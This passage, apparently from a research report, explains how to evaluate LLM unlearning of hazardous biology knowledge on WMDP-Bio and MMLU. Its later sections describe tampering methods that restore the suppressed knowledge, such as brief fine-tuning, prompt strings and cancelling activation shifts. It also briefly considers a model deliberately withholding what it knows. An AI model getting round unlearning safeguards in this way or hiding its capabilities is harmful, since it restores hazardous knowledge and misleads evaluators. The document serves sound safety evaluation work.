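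Each letter should be the right answer in 25 of the 100 examples, so that the prompt doesn't bias the model towards one letter. Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of the examples can affect many-shot results, so the experimenter should shuffle them and repeat the test a few times. Running the test with 5, 25 and 100 examples would show where the score stops rising, and therefore how many examples are needed.

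### Reading the four scores together

An invented example shows what the comparison can reveal. Suppose a researcher tests a model before unlearning, then applies four different methods to separate copies of it. Each copy takes both exams zero-shot and with the same 100 non-biology examples, under option-letter scoring. All the figures are made up:

| State of the model | WMDP-Bio, zero-shot (%) | WMDP-Bio, many-shot (%) | MMLU, zero-shot (%) | MMLU, many-shot (%) |
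|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64 | 65 | 58 | 60 |
| Only the answer format is damaged | 34 | 63 | 33 | 59 |
| Hazardous and general knowledge are lost | 31 | 32 | 45 | 47 |
| Hazardous knowledge is suppressed | 31 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| Only hazardous knowledge is lost | 31 | 32 | 57 | 59 |

Examples raise the original model's scores by a point or two, so the researcher should compare each many-shot score with the original's many-shot score. The part of a loss that the examples repair is

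repaired loss = (zero-shot before − zero-shot after) − (many-shot before − many-shot after)

For MMLU in the model with only format damage, the repaired loss is (58 − 33) − (60 − 59), or 24 points out of a 25-point loss, so the knowledge was still there. In the model that lost general knowledge, the repaired loss is (58 − 45) − (60 − 47), or zero out of a 13-point loss, so missing knowledge is the likely cause. The researcher would still want to rule out trouble with long prompts, for instance by checking whether five examples give the same result.

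Suppression leaves a different pattern. MMLU stays near its original level throughout, so the model has no general difficulty with the format, but WMDP-Bio rises from 31% to 52% after examples that contain no biology. The examples can't have taught the model the answers, so however they worked, it must already have had much of the knowledge. The rise doesn't prove that they worked by teaching a format, because Jang and colleagues raised ELM's WMDP-Bio score from about 30% to 57.3% just by putting a certain kind of irrelevant text before the question. A control prompt of about the same length, with ordinary prose in place of solved questions, would help to distinguish the effect of the format from the effect of irrelevant text.

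If WMDP-Bio accuracy stays near chance in both conditions, the result is consistent with a real loss of knowledge, but the knowledge may instead be suppressed too strongly for examples to restore it. Doshi and Cooper Stickland recovered almost all the lost scores, including some that no prompt had restored, by briefly training their models on ordinary web text.

Both tests need to be run both zero-shot and many-shot. Comparing many-shot MMLU with zero-shot WMDP-Bio is unfair because the model gets examples only on the test where the researcher wants a high score. In the invented table, the model with only format damage scores 59% on many-shot MMLU and 34% on zero-shot WMDP-Bio. The model with suppressed knowledge and the model that really lost it both score 59% and 31%. All three look like excellent unlearning, although the first two still have most of the hazardous knowledge. Running both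 tests zero-shot would at least have revealed the problem with the first model, which scored 33% on zero-shot MMLU.

A researcher could make this mistake by following each exam's convention, zero-shot for WMDP-Bio and five-shot for MMLU. The opposite mismatch, with examples only on WMDP-Bio, would be unfair to the unlearning method, since the examples might bring out hazardous knowledge while format damage lowered the MMLU score. If there is time for only one condition, zero-shot on both exams is the better choice, because it allows comparison with published results and is closer to ordinary use. Many-shot scores are most useful as a second pair, to help explain a loss already seen in the zero-shot scores.

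## How should the two scores be read together?

Before comparing models on WMDP-Bio and MMLU, a reader has to correct both scores for guessing and check that the differences between models are larger than chance variation. The comparison is then easy if one model has lost more hazardous biology knowledge than another and kept more of the rest. If it has lost more of both, the choice depends on how much general ability someone will give up to reduce the hazard.

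### Correcting for guessing

When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, its score went from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP-Bio and from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU. The first change looks like the loss of about half the model's hazardous knowledge, but a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. Zephyr-7B therefore started 38.7 points above chance and finished 6.2 points above it. The above-chance share that RMU removed is

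WMDP-Bio: (63.7 − 31.2) / (63.7 − 25) = 32.5 / 38.7 ≈ 84%

MMLU: (58.1 − 57.1) / (58.1 − 25) = 1.0 / 33.1 ≈ 3%

For SCRUB, one of the older methods, the same calculation gives 19.9 / 38.7, or 51%, on WMDP-Bio and 6.9 / 33.1, or 21%, on MMLU. The table adds the two larger models that Li and colleagues tested and the scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test, which run from 1 to 10:

| Model | WMDP-Bio (%) | Above-chance share removed (%) | MMLU (%) | Above-chance share lost (%) | MT-Bench |
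|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | – | 58.1 | – | 7.33 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 11 | 44.7 | 40 | 1.00 |
| After SSD | 50.2 | 35 | 40.7 | 53 | 5.48 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8 | 51 | 51.2 | 21 | 1.43 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 84 | 57.1 | 3 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | – | 72.6 | – | 7.65 |
| After RMU | 30.7 | 89 | 70.6 | 4 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | – | 68.2 | – | 8.30 |
| After RMU | 34.0 | 82 | 67.1 | 3 | 8.17 |

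If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75. By this estimate, Zephyr-7B knew about 52% of the WMDP-Bio answers before RMU and 8% afterwards, a fall of 84%. The estimate is crude because a model may know enough to rule out two options without knowing the answer. It is also unreliable for a model that starts near chance. If the original model scores 29%, a random drop of two points looks like a loss of half its knowledge.

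SCRUB looks much worse on MT-Bench, which scores conversation, than on MMLU. It kept 79% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance MMLU score, but its MT-Bench score fell to 1.43 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could barely converse. SSD reduced the MMLU score more, but its model could still hold a limited conversation and scored 5.48 on MT-Bench. Someone choosing between the two on WMDP-Bio and MMLU alone would pick SCRUB.

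### Sampling error

An exam is only a sample of the questions that its writers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing a standard error with every score to show how much it would typically vary with a different sample. For questions marked right or wrong, the formula is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of questions. Near chance, the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio give √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,273), or about 1.2 percentage points. MMLU, with its 14,042 questions, has a standard error of about 0.4 points at Zephyr-7B's score.

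Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU, about five standard errors above 25%, so it was clearly doing better than guessing. Because that score is uncertain, so is the share removed, which is 84% give or take about seven points. Yi-34B's 89% and Mixtral's 82% are too close to Zephyr's 84% to show that RMU works better on one model than on another.

The six points above chance do not necessarily reflect hazardous knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct on WMDP-Bio, and that Gemma-2B, a small model, tends to pick them whatever the other options are. Gemma-2B answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For 39 of these, it still chose the correct option in every order without seeing the question.

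The simple formula can also underestimate the standard error. Miller shows that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, rises from 0.44 to 1.34 points after a correction for related questions. WMDP-Bio may have a milder form of this problem, because its questions were drawn from research papers and some papers probably supplied more than one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical published standard errors for language models are 40% to 60% too small. The correction hardly affects the comparison with guessing, since guesses on related questions are independent. It matters more for predicting how the model would do on a new set of questions.

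### Comparing answers question by question

The one-point drop on MMLU is harder to judge. Both versions of Zephyr-7B answered the same questions, so the drop can't be due to one version getting easier questions. Only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong contribute to it. If the two scores had come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.42² + 0.42²), or about 0.6 points, and a drop of 1.0 could easily be chance.

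Let b be the share of questions that the model got right before unlearning and wrong afterwards, and c the share that went the other way. The change in score is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Suppose 3.5% of the MMLU answers went from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right. (These shares are invented, since Li and colleagues published only totals.) The standard error would then be 0.21 points, and a 1.0-point drop would be almost five standard errors from zero. Even if a fifth of the answers had changed, the standard error would be 0.38 points, and the drop would still probably not be due to chance.

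Pairing helps most when two models find the same questions easy and hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that for typical pairs, the paired standard error is about the same as that of a single model's score. This is about 30% smaller than the standard error from treating the scores as separate, and Wang expects a larger reduction in controlled experiments on similar models. An unlearned model and its original should be very similar on most of MMLU.

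The answers before and after unlearning are much less similar on WMDP-Bio, where successful unlearning turns most answers into guesses. Pairing helps little there, but a fall of 32.5 points is large enough to be clear without it. Pairing also helps little when comparing two unlearned models that both score close to chance. With 1,273 questions, a gap of less than about three and a half points between them could easily be luck.

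Failing to detect a difference in MMLU scores is not enough to show that unlearning left them unchanged, because a short enough exam would miss the difference even in a badly damaged model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, in which the experimenter first sets the largest change that would count as harmless, then checks that the real change is smaller. With a limit of two points and the invented standard error of 0.21, Zephyr-7B would pass, because its loss would lie between about 0.6 and 1.4 points.

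### From single points to trade-off curves

Each pair of scores describes one unlearned model, and the same method can produce very different scores with other settings. GradDiff, for example, trains a model to predict the forget texts badly and the retain texts well. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), GradDiff with a testing framework's default settings cut the MMLU score from 57.7% to 26.9%, close to guessing. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned the settings and kept 44.4%, starting from a model with a similar score. RMU varied even more, leaving MMLU at 57.1% in Li and colleagues' test and at 23.0% in *Null-Space*, which reports following RMU's original procedure.

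To draw a trade-off curve, the researcher runs a method with many settings and plots each resulting model's WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores. A model can be ignored if another has both a lower WMDP-Bio score and a higher MMLU score. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, the best trade-offs the method achieved. If one method's frontier has a higher MMLU score than another's at every WMDP-Bio score, that method is better however the two scores are weighted. If the frontiers cross, one method is better for light unlearning and the other for heavy unlearning.

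Even one pair of scores per method is sometimes enough to rank the methods. RMU, for example, removed more of WMDP-Bio and kept more of MMLU than LLMU, SSD or SCRUB. LLMU and SSD are harder to rank, because LLMU kept more of MMLU and SSD removed more of WMDP-Bio.

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports frontiers for every method it compares. It starts from each method's published settings or those of a standard framework, then widens the range in both directions until some models have barely changed and others have reached the target level of forgetting. Where a small change in a setting shifts the scores sharply, it adds values in between. All methods on a given benchmark use the same model, data, training length and random seed.

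Yang and colleagues explain why researchers can't easily skip the search. In their experiments on fictional authors, the training loss changed steadily while the test results first improved and then got worse, so researchers couldn't use the loss to decide when to stop. Settings that worked well for one model or dataset often failed on another.

They propose finding good models with less computation by averaging the weights of the original and two unlearned versions in different proportions. On WMDP, this improved both scores for all seven methods they tried. With the WGA method, for example, the combined biology and cybersecurity score fell from 27.7% to 26.4%, while MMLU rose from 51.0% to 53.7%. So the tuned models had not reached the best available trade-off between the two scores, although some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, because the search used the same exams as the final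 comparison.

### Comparing methods at the same level of forgetting

Another fair comparison adjusts each method until all have forgotten about equally, then looks only at MMLU. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, did this on Zephyr-7B, aiming for an average of about 25% across WMDP's biology and cybersecurity parts:

| Method | WMDP-Bio (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
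| Untouched | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| Sharp Min–Max | 26.0 | 26.0 | 53.5 |
| Relearning-resilient | 26.2 | 26.2 | 41.4 |
| BLUR | 26.2 | 25.3 | 54.0 |
| SAUL | 26.8 | 25.1 | 54.2 |

(BLUR here is an unlearning method, not the benchmark of mixed questions with the same name.) The methods' averages over the two hazard exams differ by less than half a point. The relearning-resilient method, designed to make lost knowledge harder to restore, clearly does the most damage, scoring almost 13 points below SAUL on MMLU. The 0.2-point difference between SAUL and BLUR is not meaningful, since Choi and colleagues report a spread of 0.3 to 0.4 points for those two scores.

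SAUL itself builds a stopping rule into the training. Let R be the model's average prediction error on the retain texts and F its error on the forget texts. SAUL looks for the model with

the smallest R, provided that F ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. During training, a weight λ controls how hard the method pushes the model to forget, and each step updates it to

λ_new = max(0, λ + μ × (τ − F))

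with μ setting the size of the adjustment. While F is below the threshold, λ grows. Once F is above it, λ shrinks and can reach zero, after which training only protects the retained knowledge. Methods without such a rule may keep damaging the model after it has forgotten enough. Choi and colleagues caution that their results on WMDP can't show how much this rule contributes, because the methods differ in several other ways, and that the best threshold may vary with the model, the data and the test.

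A weakness of matching at 25% is that once a model is guessing, further damage barely changes its WMDP-Bio score, so two models at 26% may have undergone very different amounts of unlearning. A comparison at 35% or 40% would also be informative, because it would avoid the bottom of the scale and because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40% without having seen most of the hazardous material.

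A researcher can also set a minimum for retained knowledge and compare forgetting. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) accepts only settings that keep at least 95% of the original MMLU score, then picks the one with the lowest WMDP score. For Zephyr-7B, the minimum would be an MMLU score of 55.2%. RMU's published model would pass with 57.1% and SAUL's would fail with 54.2%, though SAUL might pass with a gentler threshold.

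### Combining the scores into one number

Rankings and automated searches need a single number, and every formula for one includes a judgement about how much retained knowledge is worth. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, calculate an unlearning score before testing whether the lost knowledge can be recovered:

S = [(W_before − W_after) − (U_before − U_after)] / (W_before − 25%)

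W is the WMDP-Bio score. U measures general usefulness and is a weighted average of MMLU (one quarter), AGIEval, another set of multiple-choice exams (one quarter), and the MT-Bench score divided by 10 (one half). An unmodified model gets 0, and a model that scores at chance on WMDP-Bio and whose U is unchanged gets 1. The best of eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct was Representation Rerouting, which lowered W from 70% to 26% and U by only about one point, for a score of (44 − 1) / 45, or 0.96.

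The large weight on MT-Bench matters most for models that have trouble writing fluently. GradDiff lowered W to 25% and MMLU from 64% to 52%. If MMLU were the only measure of usefulness, it would score (45 − 12) / 45, or 0.73. Its actual score was 0.17, because it often had trouble writing fluently and got only 1.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Another formula multiplies forgetting by retention. A commenter proposed this under scasper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a blog post, with a forgetting term that is highest at 25% and declines on either side. That term gives an untouched Zephyr-7B 0.48 for forgetting nothing, because it ignores where the model started. Using the above-chance share removed for scores over 25% fixes the problem:

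P = forgetting × (share of above-chance MMLU score kept)

Below 25%, the forgetting term is the WMDP-Bio score divided by 25%, as the commenter suggested.

The simplest approach is to use one minus the WMDP-Bio accuracy as the forgetting score and average it with the MMLU accuracy. Batorski and Swoboda used this kind of average to rank the loss functions in their search.

The next table tries all three formulas on Zephyr-7B. Two of the models are invented. The wrecked model guesses on everything, and the other scores 15% on WMDP-Bio while matching RMU on MMLU. For a like-for-like comparison, U in Che and colleagues' formula is MMLU alone:

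| Model | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) | Che and colleagues' formula | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 63.7 | 58.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Wrecked | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| After SSD | 50.2 | 40.7 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| After SCRUB | 43.8 | 51.2 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Below chance | 15.0 | 57.1 | 1.23 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

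The average ranks the wrecked model above the untouched one, and this also happens with real models. In Batorski and Swoboda's experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model trained with GradDiff scored 27% on WMDP-Bio and 26% on MMLU, close to guessing on both. Its average is 0.495, compared with 0.46 for the original model. Their search still found good loss functions, since the best candidates scored well above both of these averages, but the average is a poor guide to whether a weak result is better than leaving the model unchanged.

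Che and colleagues' formula with MMLU alone also gives the wrecked model some credit, because Zephyr-7B's score could drop more on WMDP-Bio than on MMLU. Including MT-Bench would remove most of that credit. The product gives both worthless models zero, so it is the safest of the three on this test. But it still won't reflect bad writing unless the retention term includes a writing test.

The invented below-chance model gets the highest score from both the formula and the average. The deviation score that Yang and colleagues used on the fictional-author benchmark has the same problem. It measures the distance from an ideal model with 0% on the forget test and 100% on the retain test, so a fall from 25% to 15% on the forget test counts as progress.

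### What a score below 25% can mean

Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should lower WMDP accuracy to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, or below it. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) treats lower accuracy as stronger unlearning, with no lower limit, while the *Null-Space* paper counts the score nearest to 25% as the best. Aiming for 25% is more sensible, because a model that knows nothing about the subject can't consistently avoid the right answers.

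Suppose a model can identify the right answer to a fraction *a* of the questions but never chooses it, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is 25% × (1 − *a*). A score of 15% would then mean that the model can still identify at least 40% of the answers. Unlearning could cause this if it trained the model to give the correct answer a low probability without removing what the model uses to identify it.

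A model can also score exactly 25% while avoiding answers it recognises as correct. Suppose it recognises and avoids the correct answer on 30% of the questions, answers another 10% correctly and guesses on the remaining 60%. It will score 0 + 10 + 15, or 25%.

*Leak@k* (2025) tested for avoidance by adding a fifth option to WMDP-Bio, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it for 12.4% of the questions, the model unlearned with RMU for 62.5% and the one unlearned with NPO for 94.2%. The NPO model strongly avoids the four ordinary answers, which the usual test can't detect because it requires the model to pick one of them. This doesn't show that the model kept the knowledge, since a model that had lost it should choose the fifth option too. In written replies, the NPO model sometimes replaced sensitive information with rows of symbols and often produced gibberish, so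 damage probably explains some of its choices.

Some scores below 25% may come from guessing or from a model that has collapsed into giving the same letter every time. Guessing can ordinarily produce WMDP-Bio scores as low as about 22.6%, so a score of 24% is within that range. A model that always gives the same letter can score lower still if that letter is seldom correct. In the *Null-Space* results, RMU's 22.95% on MMLU is more than five standard errors below chance, but nothing in the experiment trained the model to avoid correct answers on law or mathematics. GradDiff and another method, gradient ascent, have the same biology score and the same MMLU score to two decimal places, which is easy to explain if both models always gave the same letter. Counting how often a model chooses A, B, C and D would show whether it has collapsed in this way.

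Those results also show why closeness to 25% on WMDP-Bio can't be the only criterion. The RMU and NPO models came closest, at 24.7%, but scored about 23% on MMLU. The paper's own method was the furthest of the six, at 27.3%, but was the only one to stay above 50% on MMLU.

The right target may also be somewhat above 25%, because the exam includes harmless questions and the wording can give clues to the answers. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* estimated a minimum of about 30% for WMDP's cybersecurity part and reports a score of 37% for its own method. That would be a perfect result if the model could answer every harmless question, a possibility the paper raises but did not test.

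### How much loss is acceptable?

Even after these corrections, choosing between methods such as RMU and SAUL means weighing a lower hazard score against a lower general score. On Zephyr-7B, RMU removed 84% of the above-chance score on WMDP-Bio and 3% on MMLU, while SAUL removed 95% and 12%. SAUL scores 4.4 points lower than RMU on WMDP-Bio and 2.9 points lower on MMLU, so it is the better choice if a one-point drop on WMDP-Bio is worth more than about two-thirds of a point on MMLU. SAUL comes out slightly ahead under all three formulas above.

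There is a good case against accepting a loss on MMLU to remove the last few points above chance on WMDP-Bio. Those points may reflect clues in the wording of the questions more than hazardous knowledge, in which case removing them makes nobody safer. The loss on MMLU may also fall mostly on medicine and biology, which the average score would hide. But someone who thinks a small remaining chance of helping someone cause a pandemic matters more than having a slightly worse assistant would accept the loss, and might accept a much larger one.

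How much each score matters also depends on who will use the model. A company that answers questions about train tickets gives up almost nothing if its model loses its knowledge of virology, while a medical school could find the same model useless. If approved researchers can still use the original model, as Li and colleagues suggest, a developer can remove more from the public version. If the weights will be public, the hazard score should count for more because the developer can't monitor what people ask, but the result then also depends on how well the unlearning lasts through further training.

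Li and colleagues had to make a similar judgement about chemistry. They left the model's hazardous chemistry knowledge in place because they were unsure that the benefit of removing it would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

A developer can make the judgement explicit by setting two limits before testing. If the limits are 35% on WMDP-Bio and a two-point loss on MMLU, RMU's version of Zephyr-7B passes and SAUL's fails. If they are 30% and five points, the results are reversed.

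## Does a low WMDP-Bio score mean the knowledge is gone?

A low WMDP-Bio score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, even when the MMLU score hasn't changed. A model that still has the knowledge but can't use it on the test gets the same two scores as a model that has lost it. To tell them apart, researchers have to alter the model or question it differently, then retest it. In most of these experiments the model regained much of its lost score, although in some it may have learned part of the knowledge during the experiment.

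### Why suppression and removal look alike

Removal means the knowledge is no longer in the model's weights, while suppression means the weights still hold it but something stops the model from using it to answer.

Two models can give the four option letters similar probabilities on the question about which animal lays eggs, but for different reasons. One has no trace of the fact. The other identifies "platypus" in its middle layers, but its later layers scramble the result. Option-letter scoring records a guess in both cases. Both models still answer questions about law and algebra as well as before, so they keep their MMLU scores. A model that deliberately withheld what it knew about dangerous subjects would also have a low WMDP-Bio score and an unchanged MMLU score.

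Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning process. U has removed the fact if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the training texts had reported that year, the unlearned weights would differ only by the usual randomness of training. Even someone with unlimited time to study them couldn't work out the year. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from other facts, and nobody can calculate I for a real language model. It is still far stricter than a low exam score, which shows only that the answer fails to come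 out in one particular way.

### What happens to the answer inside the model

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity part, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. A Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that some of the 23 models scored close to 25% under option-letter scoring, but that under cloze scoring, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer's text first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

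The methods hid the answers in two ways. In those that looked most successful under option-letter scoring, cybersecurity text acted like a hidden trigger, setting off a disturbance that spoiled the model's later calculations. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the answer seemed to form partway through the model and then be outweighed near the output.

Some of this was easy to reverse. In a few models, the researchers restored several dozen of about 460,000 neurons, the small units that make up a layer, to their earlier state, and some of the lost answers moved back into first place. For CUT, the forerunner of RMU, and another method called K-FADE, cancelling a single shift in the activations raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

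These results concern cybersecurity, which WMDP's forget corpus covers less well than biology, so some of the knowledge may have survived because the methods never targeted it. But this gap in coverage can't explain answers that disappeared and then came back.

### Why a failed probe proves little

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. Li and colleagues tried probes on models unlearned with RMU, and Deeb and Roger report that such probes don't reach high accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because RMU fills the activations of hazardous text with large meaningless values. A probe would have little to detect there even if the weights still held every fact. Deeb and Roger add that people have got hazardous answers out of RMU models with the right prompts.

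Later experiments more directly contradict the view that a low score means the knowledge is gone. In 2026 a researcher took six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method, and tried to cancel the shift that unlearning had added to their activations. The RMU model's WMDP-Bio score rose from 28.0% to 53.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. The MMLU score stayed flat, and cancelling random shifts of the same kind made no real difference. The knowledge behind the recovered answers must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

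The same researcher also checked whether unlearned models were simply refusing to answer. Switching off refusal in ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to zero but didn't raise its WMDP-Bio score, so refusal wasn't what held that model's score down. The other five models didn't allow a clean test.

*Suppression is not Deletion* reports that probes did recover knowledge of outdated programming commands from code-writing models that researchers had tried to make forget them. None of the four unlearning methods tested was RMU, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result. It does suggest that a probe's success depends on how the unlearning method hides knowledge, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

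### Training on some facts and testing others

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model to see whether its score recovers faster than it would if the model were learning the material for the first time. That baseline speed is hard to know. If a model recovers after 50 steps of training on the removed material, it may have kept the knowledge, or it may have learned it anew quickly.

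Deeb and Roger get round this by testing facts that the training doesn't contain:

1. They collect facts that nobody could work out from one another.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They split the facts at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V.
4. They fine-tune the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

A model can't work out the year of one event from the year of another, so if the facts in V are gone, training on T shouldn't bring them back. If the method has only suppressed the whole category, training the model to answer T may also help it recover the facts in V.

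The published WMDP questions don't fit this design, because some of them depend on the same piece of information and others test a skill. Deeb and Roger therefore made a cleaned version, WMDP-Deduped. They divided it into five parts of 157 questions each, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test part. They did the same with the years of twentieth-century events and with groups of MMLU subjects. They used plain statements of the facts for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method couldn't succeed just by disrupting how the model handles one format.

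The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the methods were RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger chose settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% with every method for facts the model learned in its original training, including those in WMDP-Deduped.

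Giving the original model the same retraining is a good precaution, because practice with the format might raise any model's score. The ratio of the two scores makes recovery look somewhat larger than it is, because it ignores the 25% expected from guessing. If the original model scores 65% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 57.2%. The above-chance share recovered is then (57.2 − 25) / (65 − 25), or about 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

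Deeb and Roger ran two checks. To see whether retraining teaches the answers, they took a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Its best score in many attempts was 31.2%, a little above chance, and part of the excess is probably luck. To see whether retraining can recover knowledge that is certainly there, they taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them using only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

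Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so heavily that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back accuracy on the dates. Unlearning worked better on birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly before. The recovery rate for those was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. Tests that use freshly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on biology that a model learned from thousands of texts.

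A model can also pass this test without having lost any knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on the facts in T might not bring back those in V. The test also works only for knowledge that can be split into independent facts, and Deeb and Roger give programming as an example of an ability that can't be.

### How much came back, by method

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using five ways of recovering knowledge through prompts and six that change the model's activations or weights. The table shows the best result of each kind. The share recovered is the rise after changing the model, divided by the fall that unlearning had caused:

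| Model | WMDP-Bio (%) | After best prompts (%) | After best change to the model (%) | Share of lost score recovered (%) | MMLU before recovery (%) | MT-Bench before recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 64 | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93 | 52 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84 | 60 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88 | 59 | 7.1 |
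| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102 | 59 | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19 | 54 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85 | 63 | 7.8 |

Fine-tuning was especially effective. It took at most 16 steps and 128 training examples, and a single step raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods.

ELM and Representation Rerouting look at least as good as RMU on WMDP-Bio and MMLU before recovery. After recovery, RMU looks better than either, although its model also regained most of its lost score. Only TAR resisted recovery, but its model could barely write a coherent reply, so that resistance has little practical use.

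RepNoise was designed to resist fine-tuning, but fine-tuning still raised its score to 65%. Deeb and Roger also tested a RepNoise model. After trying a wide range of training settings, they raised its accuracy to that of the original model given the same training. A tester who tries only one setting could mistake a model that is hard to fine-tune for one that has lost the knowledge.

### Can a test teach the model what it claims to find?

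*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that a recovery test may add information to the model, which may then be counted as recovered.

They demonstrate this with TOFU, the collection of facts about invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can pick up. In a relearning test, the tester would have mistaken this rise for knowledge left over from earlier training.

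Prompts can carry information too. Some recovery tests put an automatically generated string of 100 tokens before every question. Choosing one of four answers takes two bits of information, so a string that supplied the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions would need

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

while 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. The string therefore has room for the answers. Having room for them doesn't show that it contains them, and the researchers who made such strings used fewer than ten questions to do it, so it is hard to see how the other answers would have got in. Feng and colleagues also report an experiment. They trained a small Llama model until it had memorised WMDP-Bio, used it to generate a string, and put that string before the questions for the original small model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried answers,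 or it may have helped a weak model make better use of what it already knew. In both cases the score rose by 14 points in a model that nobody had unlearned, so a similar rise in an unlearned model isn't proof of hidden knowledge.

Their other objection is that the score depends on how the model has to answer. With one such string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% on WMDP-Bio under option-letter scoring but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer. Fine-tuning also restored option-letter scores much better than cloze scores, particularly after NPO. Shone and Dunlap found the opposite pattern, in which cloze scoring detected knowledge that option-letter scoring missed, so neither method is safe to use alone. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) likewise warns that multiple-choice scores may hide what an unlearned model writes in answer to an open question.

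### Which relearning tests meet the objection

Deeb and Roger's design meets the first objection fairly well, since the retraining data leaves out the tested facts and a model that had never learned the birthdays stayed near chance. The design is weaker for biology, where facts are related, than for invented birthdays, which are independent by construction. WMDP-Deduped has fewer overlaps than the original exam, but its questions could still share patterns of wording, as TOFU's do. Applying the same retraining to a model that had never learned the hazardous material would show how much those patterns raise the score.

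Another good way to check whether the knowledge is still there is to fine-tune the model on very little text, or on text about something else, because such training is unlikely to teach the answers. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned an RMU model on five texts from the retain set. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. That is about 400 more correct answers, far more than five texts could plausibly teach. The earlier experiment by Doshi and Cooper Stickland used ordinary web text, which is also unlikely to teach the answers.

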